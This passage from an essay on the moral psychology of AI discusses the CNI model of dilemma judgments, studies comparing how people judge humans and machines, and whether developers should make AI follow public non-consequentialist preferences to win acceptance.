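Only in the first case do people want the AI to pay more attention to consequences than the human does.

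Researchers need three more versions of the dilemma to tell the three cases apart. In the second version, the virus causes only stomach cramps, so killing the student does more harm than good. In the other two, the student will die of the virus unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, so a norm in favour of saving a life supports acting. Sending her home could spread the virus, which would cause cramps in one of these versions and deaths in the other.

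The same steps give the formulas for these three versions. Approval is (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) for killing the student to prevent cramps, 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I for saving her at the risk of cramps, and (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) for saving her at the risk of other people's deaths. The table gives the model's predicted approval rates for the example.

| Decision | Human | AI, higher C | AI, lower N | AI, lower I |
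|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the student to prevent deaths | 40% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Kill the student to prevent cramps | 20% | 16% | 32% | 32% |
| Save the student, risking cramps | 80% | 84% | 68% | 92% |
| Save the student, risking deaths | 60% | 48% | 48% | 72% |

C, the first row minus the second, is 36 points in the second column of figures and 20 in the others. The last two rows distinguish a weaker norm from a preference for action, because people who give norms less weight are less willing for the AI to rescue the student, while people who think the AI should intervene are more willing.

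Researchers have found differences of this kind between groups of people. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* compared Chinese participants who scored high on a test of internet addiction with others who scored low. N was 0.20 for the high scorers and 0.36 for the low scorers, but C did not differ detectably. In an ordinary trolley experiment, the lower N would have made the high scorers look more utilitarian, even though there was no clear sign that they cared more about consequences.

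### Applying the model to machines

No published study appears to have used the CNI model to compare judgments of humans and machines. None of the 67 studies (16,532 participants) that Gawronski and Ng reviewed made this comparison. *Anger Speaks Louder?* (2024) used CNI dilemmas with a ChatGPT-based assistant, but the assistant's role was to object to whatever the participant had chosen. Zhang and colleagues mention the model as a way to overcome the limits of their experiments. They also suggest that their participants may have been more willing to accept any action in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma.

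Such a study would not be hard to run. Most CNI dilemmas ask participants what they themselves would do or find acceptable, but Gawronski and Ng describe an Australian study in which students judged someone else, such as a hospital director called Chris. Researchers could replace Chris with an AI system.

In the Australian study, students became more opposed to action in general when they read that the agent had selfish intentions, but C and N did not detectably change. People's view of an agent can therefore affect whether they want it to act, so the choice of agent could affect the answers in the mine experiments. Participants may think that a company puts a repair robot at the controls so that it will intervene, and approve of the diversion mainly for that reason.

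In some experiments, neither option is to do nothing, so a preference for acting can't be mistaken for a preference for saving more people. Their results are mixed. When everyone in Sundvall and colleagues' boat story was equally innocent or guilty, people seemed to give the number of people saved more weight for the android than for the human. But Mayer and colleagues found no such difference between the car and the driver in the larger of their two road experiments.

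An experiment can also find no difference in approval even though people apply different standards to the human and the AI. In the model, if people give norms less weight for the AI director (N = 0.2) but are more reluctant to let it act (I = 0.69), approval is about 40%, the same as for the human.

Effects can cancel out like this. Gawronski and Ng found that when people say whether they would do something, rather than whether it is acceptable, they follow norms less closely and lean more towards inaction. In a trolley dilemma, these two differences have opposite effects on people's answers, so neither may be visible in the results. Chen and Xie found that people permitted the diversion equally often for the man and the robot. A similar pair of differences could have cancelled out there, although it is simpler to suppose that people judged the man and the robot alike.

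### Objections to the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the model depends on answers they call "perverse", which go against both consequences and norms. An example is approving of killing the student to prevent stomach cramps. Researchers can't estimate I without enough of these answers. Baron and Goodwin think people give them because the stories leave it unclear which norm applies or which outcome is worse. If so, two groups may get different scores because they understand the stories differently, not because they have different values.

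Gawronski and Ng reply that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them. They also cite an analysis in which changing the consequences and norms affected people's answers as intended in all but one scenario.

This defends the model as a description, but the objection would still matter in a study of machines. Someone might think an AI predicts outbreaks better than a human director does, and so be more willing to let it act on its prediction. C would then be higher for the AI even if that person valued lives the same way in both cases. In four experiments that Gawronski and Ng review, C fell when the stories described outcomes that "might" happen instead of outcomes that "will" happen, so beliefs about accuracy probably affect it. Researchers would need to measure how accurate participants think each agent is.

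The model also measures I less reliably than the other parameters. When the same people answered again a month later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. This matters because I is the parameter that would show whether people think a machine's job is to intervene. Large experiments can still detect differences in I between groups, even if one person's score is not very informative.

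Even a high C would not show that people want a fully utilitarian machine. C depends on whether people respond to overall costs and benefits, and the dilemmas don't test whether they would treat a stranger and a family member alike. In the studies that Gawronski and Ng review, C had no clear link to impartial concern for everyone's welfare. People who were more accepting of instrumental harm had lower N and I, but no clear difference in C. The dilemmas also cover only harm and care, so they can't test the value fork over fairness that Kneer and Viehoff report.

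### Written stories and narrow samples

The robot experiments mostly rely on one or two short stories, and the choice of story can matter a great deal. In *When I Choose for You*, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska had 20 people in Italy choose between a "utilitarian" and a "deontological" answer to 42 dilemmas on behalf of a person sitting next to them. The variance in choices between dilemmas was about seven times the variance between participants. The study is small and preliminary, and the researchers plan to replace the person with a robot but have not yet done so. But if judgments about machines vary in the same way, adding participants to a one-story experiment would do little to show how people judge machines in general.

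It is also uncertain how well answers to written dilemmas predict behaviour. In two studies that Gawronski and Ng describe, participants predicted coin tosses and could earn money by lying about how often they were right. People with a higher N (sensitivity to moral norms) lied less, whether the money went to them or to a charity. But people with a higher C (sensitivity to consequences) were no more likely to lie for the charity, although this would have served the greater good. Answers about machines may also predict only imperfectly whether people would use a machine or protest against it.

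Many participants are students or online workers. The Debrief's *An Ethical Dilemma* notes that the students in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment were mostly women, with an average age of 19. The gender imbalance could affect the results, since Armbruster and colleagues found gender differences.

Apart from the Moral Machine, most of the evidence comes from the United States, Japan, China and a few European countries. Even across these countries, people may give similar answers for different reasons. Gawronski and Ng report that Japanese participants generally prefer inaction more strongly than Americans do. Some of the reluctance to sacrifice a person that Komatsu and colleagues expected in Japan may therefore be reluctance to act at all.

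### Imagined robots and real AI systems

Participants in these experiments usually judge machines they have never encountered. Bonnefon and colleagues describe some of the research, including work on how driverless cars should distribute risk, as speculation about what is not yet possible. People may answer differently about systems they know.

*How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* used more realistic cases. The researchers took moral wrongs by AI systems that people had reported encountering and wrote nearly identical stories about humans. In the first study, participants judged the humans' behaviour more wrong, intentional and blameworthy than the AI systems' behaviour, the opposite of the usual result for car crashes. However, participants still read stories, and the cases were not sacrificial dilemmas.

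Other recent studies concern AI advisers, which are more like today's chatbots than a repair robot is. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people's trust in such advisers did not depend simply on whether the AI acted friendly or logical. In Wolff's experiments, deontological advice made people more likely to choose the deontological option, but utilitarian advice had little effect.

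Real chatbots may also behave differently from the robots that people imagine. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a comparison of several versions of the language model Llama 3.1, in which the version trained to be a chatbot had a strong bias towards inaction and the version without this training did not. If people get to know AI through cautious chatbots, they may become less inclined to think that machines are supposed to intervene.

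There is little evidence so far on whether familiarity with AI changes people's answers. Chen and Xie did not detect a difference between participants who knew more about AI and those who knew less in how they responded to a reminder that engineers had programmed the robot. Armbruster and colleagues found that negative attitudes towards robots predicted how much people blamed and trusted artificial agents, but someone can use AI every day and still dislike it. A better test would randomly assign some people to use an AI assistant for several weeks, then ask them and a comparison group to judge a human and a machine in the same dilemmas.

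## What the findings mean for the argument that AI should defer to public morality

The case for deference combines a moral claim with predictions about how people will react to AI. It has four premises:

1. Developers should design AI systems to produce the best consequences.
2. The public has non-consequentialist preferences about what AI systems should do.
3. If developers defy these preferences, people will distrust or reject the systems, or turn against AI more widely.
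4. This reaction will do more harm than the systems would do good by making better individual decisions.

The argument's conclusion is that developers should make AI follow the public's non-consequentialist preferences. A consequentialist can recommend such a machine even though it sometimes lets more people die. The first premise is about choosing a design, and a consequentialist judges a design by all its consequences, including whether anyone uses it.

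### The ethical opt-out

Consequentialists have long reasoned this way about people. The forum post *"Naive Consequentialism" as a Thought-Terminating cliche* notes that when critics raise the case of a surgeon who kills one patient to give the organs to others, consequentialists usually reply that the killing would endanger everyone's trust. If patients then stayed away from hospitals, the killing could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

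The closest published argument about machines comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. They imagine ethicists agreeing that self-driving cars should always minimise casualties, even by sacrificing their own passengers. If this puts buyers off, the cars will save nobody. They call this the ethical opt-out. People can opt out of other systems too, for example by refusing to register as organ donors or voting for judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms.

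Donors might have reason to object, because kidney-exchange programmes have disagreed about priorities. One programme gave patients slightly more points for being at the donor's transplant centre than for being 17, while another gave four times as many points for being 17 as for being at the same centre.

Bonnefon and colleagues say that accommodating people's preferences and persuading people to abandon them both require knowing what people find acceptable. They take no side on which to do. They therefore support the third premise without endorsing the conclusion that developers should obey the public.

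Some of their evidence comes from their earlier surveys. In one, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants rated how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 out of 100 without regulation, but 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. The researchers warn that such a requirement could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

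These results support the third and fourth premises but not the second, because most participants already thought the sacrifice was right. The opt-out argument therefore supports deferring to whatever preferences determine whether people use a machine, and these are not always moral preferences.

### Trust in people who refuse to sacrifice

Research on trust between people offers another reason to expect a backlash. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) showed participants two people's answers to the footbridge dilemma. One person favoured pushing the man because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other said that killing people is just wrong.

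Participants then imagined playing a trust game with each person. In this game, a participant has 30 cents and can send any part of it to the other player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the other player decides how much to give back. Participants sent 63% of their money to the person who rejected the push and 40% to the person who favoured it. Other participants, who each played with only one of the two people and for real money, sent 59% and 40% respectively.

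Participants didn't simply prefer partners who agreed with them. Those who favoured pushing the man did not consistently prefer a partner who also favoured it. Even among the few who thought pushing was not at all wrong, 35% would rather have played with the person who rejected it. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Bostyn and Roets confirmed the main finding in 2017.

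Daniel Kahneman's explanation, in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Crockett, is that a consequentialist may in some circumstances decide to break the rule you were relying on. Everett and colleagues suggest more specifically that people want partners who will respect them and not use them as a mere means. They tested this by changing the dilemma. The table shows the share of their money that participants sent to each person.

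| Dilemma | Sent to the person who rejected the sacrifice | Sent to the person who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man off the footbridge | 63% | 40% |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Diverting the trolley with a switch | 53% | 59% |

The trapdoor result shows that the distrust is not only a reaction to physical assault. In the switch case, where the death is a side effect, the distrust disappeared. In a larger experiment with 740 people, 64% of those who read the switch dilemma preferred to partner with the person who favoured the sacrifice, while 70% of those who read the footbridge dilemma preferred to partner with the person who rejected it.

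People don't always trust rigid rule-followers more. In one dilemma, a trapped soldier begs his leader to kill him before the enemy can torture him to death. Participants sent 64% of their money to a person who would kill the soldier and 51% to a person who refused because killing is wrong. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) also questions how general the preference for rule-followers is. A developer who wanted people to trust a machine would therefore do better to follow the public's view of each kind of case than to give the machine an absolute rule against killing.

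All these participants were judging people, not machines. Someone who would push a stranger off a bridge might also cheat you in a trust game, but people don't have that worry about a repair robot. The advice experiments by Myers and Everett suggest that people also distrust machines that endorse killing someone as a means to an end, though much of that distrust arose because people disagreed with the advice.

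Trust in a machine also depends on more than its moral choices. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies (3,895 participants in total) in which people inferred from an AI's intelligence that it was morally competent and well motivated. A capable system might therefore keep people's trust even if they dislike some of its choices.

People may also become more willing to use a system without trusting it more. In Liu and Moore's *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions*, participants were more willing to act on an AI's verdicts when the verdicts matched their beliefs, but they did not trust the AI more or think it fairer. To test the third premise, researchers would have to measure whether people use or oppose a system, as well as whether they trust it.

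### A model of acceptance

The fourth premise compares two losses, and a simple model shows how they trade off:

total benefit = rate of acceptance × benefit per use

The benefit per use is how much better things go with the machine than without it. Suppose a developer can build a machine that conforms to the public's moral rule or one that always chooses the best outcome. Let *a* be the conforming machine's rate of acceptance and *b* the maximising machine's benefit per use. Let *L* be the share of acceptance that the developer loses by defying the public, and *G* the share of the benefit per use that the developer loses by conforming. The totals are:

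- conforming machine: *a* × (1 − *G*)*b*
- maximising machine: (1 − *L*)*a* × *b*

If *a* and *b* are positive, they cancel when the two totals are compared, and conforming does more good whenever *L* is greater than *G*. The developer should therefore conform if the share of users lost by defying the public would be larger than the share of the benefit lost by conforming.

#### Two publics

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 mines could install an automatic control system. It saves one life per mine each year by preventing ordinary accidents. The runaway-train dilemma also arises each year in one mine out of every hundred, and diverting the train saves a net three lives, which adds an average of 0.03 lives per mine. A system that diverts the train therefore saves 1.03 lives per mine each year and one that never does saves 1.00, so *G* is 0.03 / 1.03, or about 3%.

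Now suppose that 800 mines would install the system that behaves as the public wants, but only 600 would install the other. The table gives the lives saved each year.

| Public | System that never diverts | System that diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the sacrifice | 800 × 1.00 = 800 | 600 × 1.03 = 618 |
| Expects the sacrifice | 600 × 1.00 = 600 | 800 × 1.03 = 824 |

If the public rejects the sacrifice, conforming saves 182 more lives a year, even though the system lets four miners die whenever the dilemma arises. Conforming would still save more lives if defying the public deterred only 30 of the 800 mines. If the public expects the sacrifice, the diverting system is both more popular and better in each dilemma, so a consequentialist gives up nothing by conforming. A developer who misread this public and built the non-diverting system would lose 224 lives a year.

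Conforming sacrifices so little in this example because the dilemma is a tiny part of what the system does. The same is probably true of cars, since most of the lives they would save would be saved by avoiding ordinary crashes. If the median ratings of 59 and 21 were actual rates of purchase, *L* would be 64%, far more than rare dilemmas could make up for. But people were rating an imagined purchase, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the ratings reflect public feeling at the very start of a new debate.

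#### A machine whose whole job is the dilemma

The result changes when the machine only makes the disputed choice. In the hospital example, there is one course of a drug and two patients, one who would gain ten years of life from it and one who would gain six. Suppose that doctors deciding on their own average nine years, because they sometimes misjudge who would gain more. An AI that always picks the patient who would gain more achieves ten years, and an AI that tosses a coin averages eight.

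Compared with leaving the decision to a doctor, each use of the maximising AI then adds a year of life and each use of the coin-tossing AI loses one. Making the coin-tossing AI more popular increases the loss. If the public would accept only the coin-tossing AI, a consequentialist who counts only years of life should leave the decision to the doctors. The case for deference is therefore much stronger for a car or a mine control system than for an AI that allocates scarce treatments.

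### Testing the second premise by domain

Whether the public and the consequentialist disagree depends on the decision. The table shows what most people seem to want from a machine in the experiments covered so far.

| Decision | What people seem to want | Conflict with consequentialism |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting a train, with one death as a side effect | Make the sacrifice | None in the standard case |
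| How many people a car should save | Save more people | None |
| Pushing someone to stop a trolley | Mostly refrain | Yes |
| Saving an innocent man or two people who caused the accident | Save the innocent man | Yes |
| Saving a child or an old person from a car | Treat them equally, if that answer is offered | Yes, if years of life count |
| Dividing scarce medical resources | More support for fairness from an AI than from a human | Depends on whether the majority wants fairness |
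| Forcing medication on a patient who refuses it | Respect the refusal | Yes, if the treatment would do more good |
| Whether a machine should decide at all | Leave it to a human, perhaps with a machine's advice | Yes, if the machine would decide better |

In the first two rows the second premise is false, so the case for deference is not needed. In the most-studied dilemma in this field, a consequentialist can therefore follow the public without accepting a worse outcome, at least when sacrificing one life saves four or five.

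The preference for saving the innocent fits the argument best. Most people hold it about robots, and one more person dies whenever a lifeguard robot acts on it. A robot that respected it could still do much good in ordinary rescues.

If people want no machine to decide, a developer can satisfy them only by withdrawing the machine or making it an adviser, not by giving it better rules. Withdrawing it to avoid rejection would cause the loss the developer feared, because a machine that nobody uses has no benefit. Withdrawal would make sense only if using the machine did harm elsewhere, for example by turning people against other AI systems that save more lives.

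### Opposition from a minority

The third premise doesn't require a majority to object. In the mine example, suppose 800 mines would install either system, but the diverting system might provoke a campaign that ends in a ban. If *p* is the probability of a ban, the diverting system saves an average of 824 × (1 − *p*) lives a year. This is less than 800 if *p* exceeds about 3%, and a small, determined group might create a risk of that size.

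In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in how strongly people moralised AI predicted a 42% drop in their use of it.

These findings suggest that a backlash is more likely, but they don't necessarily support deference. People who object to AI as such will object to both control systems, so conforming to public morality won't placate them. Only people whose reaction depends on what the machine does can make *L* larger. A determined minority may also oppose deference, such as the families of four miners who died when a system could have diverted the train but didn't.

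### Judgments before and after an accident

Most surveys collect opinions about a machine before any accident, but public anger usually follows one. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, list overreactions to accidents as an obstacle to adoption, separate from the ethical dilemmas. In their opt-out chapter, Bonnefon and colleagues note that the first death in a car in self-driving mode, in June 2016, drew more media attention than the roughly 15,000 accidents that human drivers had in the United States that day.

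Blame is a better guide to public anger than stated norms are, but it can help a developer choose between designs only if people blame the machine more for one choice than for the other. In the car experiments by Mayer and colleagues, people judged the machine more harshly than a human driver whatever it did. Extra blame of this kind is a reason to prevent accidents, not to adopt a different moral rule.

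The public may also never see a clear dilemma. Bonnefon and colleagues expect the moral trade-offs in a car's software to show up in statistics. One car model might kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, while another might kill one passenger for every seven. People could object to the second model without knowing of any crash in which the car chose between lives.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that discussing such trade-offs does harm, though developers might be tempted to keep them quiet. The opt-out chapter includes an experiment with 264 people who had never heard of the dilemmas that self-driving cars face. Reading three of these dilemmas before answering made no detectable difference to how safe participants expected the cars to be or how willing they were to buy one.

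Chen and Xie's warning about backlash is a reason to follow people's judgments of a machine's makers rather than of the machine itself. But a mine owner comparing products may think only of the robot. A developer who wants to prevent rejection should use the judgment people are likely to make when deciding whether to accept the machine.

### Whose preferences affect acceptance

Bonnefon and colleagues argue that pedestrians and other road users should have a say in how self-driving cars distribute risk, because the cars affect their safety too. The acceptance argument gives them much less influence than it gives buyers. A pedestrian can opt out of other people's cars only by supporting a ban. The model counts his death as a harm, but includes his moral views only if he can affect how many self-driving cars people use.

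Under this argument, the views of a wealthy minority of early buyers could matter more than those of everyone else on the road. A consequentialist could accept that, but it makes the argument very different from a democratic case for following public morality.

### Screening the public's preferences

Developers might have other reasons to consult the public. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) reject both deferring completely to the public and ignoring it. They argue that complete deference would let majorities impose their prejudices. But moral theories conflict, and they too rely on intuitions, those of a few philosophers who can also be swayed by how a question is worded. They add that public support gives a policy some democratic legitimacy.

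The proposed procedure has two main steps. In the first, policymakers screen the data by setting aside answers that depend on wording, question order or passing moods, checking that the respondents represent the population, and comparing what people say with what they do. The comparison can change the result, since some studies using virtual reality and other realistic choices suggest that written dilemmas understate people's willingness to sacrifice some lives to save more.

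In the second step, policymakers compare the remaining preferences with several moral theories. A preference has a stronger claim to shape policy the more theories support it, and no claim if every reasonable theory rejects it, however popular it is. Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell had already set out both conditions in *From public preferences to ethical policy* (2019), a shorter article on self-driving cars.

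Two preferences from the Moral Machine results illustrate the test. The preference for saving women over men fails because utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists all reject it. The preference for saving more people passes because utilitarians support it, as do contractualists who ask what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian. Some strict egalitarians would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, but in one study only 2 of 109 participants did so.

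#### Biased preferences and real refusals

Screening out biased preferences suits a developer who wants a justified policy, but not one who only wants to avoid rejection. If buyers refuse a car because of a prejudice, the lost sales lead to as many deaths as if they had refused on principle. A consequentialist who defers to the public only to win acceptance therefore can't ignore a preference just because it is biased. She can still count the harm that a discriminatory car would do, which may be reason enough not to build it.

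Savulescu and colleagues also argue that governments can respond to reluctant buyers with incentives or even coercion. In the model, a subsidy raises acceptance of the maximising machine and so reduces *L*. But coercion can provoke a backlash. In one of the 2015 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants thought it about equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm to sacrifice the person in the car. They were more willing to have the law require this of algorithms than of human drivers, but average support was still below the midpoint of the scale.

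#### Preferences that depend on wording

Preferences that shift with wording are a weak guide on either approach. Someone looking for considered moral views should discard them as unreliable. A developer trying to predict a backlash doesn't know which wording the public will see. Her survey may ask about switching a train onto a side rail, while a newspaper reports that a robot aimed a train at a miner. She would do better to test several descriptions, including hostile ones, and give most weight to preferences that stay the same across all of them.

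Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that developers can't avoid making moral choices by surveying people. Someone has to decide who gets a say, how to measure their views and how to combine them. If miners want the control system to divert the train and their families don't, deciding by majority vote is itself a moral decision about whose view matters.

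#### Experts and the public

Bonnefon and colleagues suggest comparing the level of agreement among experts with the level among the public. If experts agree and the public is divided, policymakers should follow the experts and explain why. If experts reasonably disagree and the public agrees, policymakers may follow the public, provided that its agreement holds up across different methods and doesn't come from prejudice. The hardest case is when experts agree on one view and the public agrees on the opposite one.

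Philosophers disagree about most of the dilemmas in these experiments, so on this approach the public's view would often carry weight. On innocence, for example, Savulescu and colleagues point out that utilitarians care about who caused an accident only because of the consequences, while contractualists can appeal directly to what people deserve. A policymaker could therefore give weight to the public's preference for saving the innocent fisherman even without predicting a backlash.

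### Mistaken preferences

Some philosophers think that the public's deontological preferences are mistaken. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. They cite, among others, Joshua Greene's argument that deontological values are less justified than consequentialist ones.

If Greene is correct, developers have less reason to treat public opinion as evidence about what is right, which weakens the approach of Savulescu and colleagues. But that wouldn't refute the case for deference, which requires only that people act on their preferences. It would make persuading the public more attractive, because people who changed their minds would accept the maximising machine, and it could then save the extra lives.

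The mine example also covers only one year, and conforming may do harm that builds up over time. If machines follow a mistaken rule for decades, people may come to regard it as settled. Dale and Saad observe that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They see little wrong with a personal assistant that follows the wishes of the only person it can significantly affect, but think a system able to shape humanity's future should not depend on any one person's preferences. For a system like that, a small gain in acceptance today would be a poor reason to build in a rule that later generations might reject.
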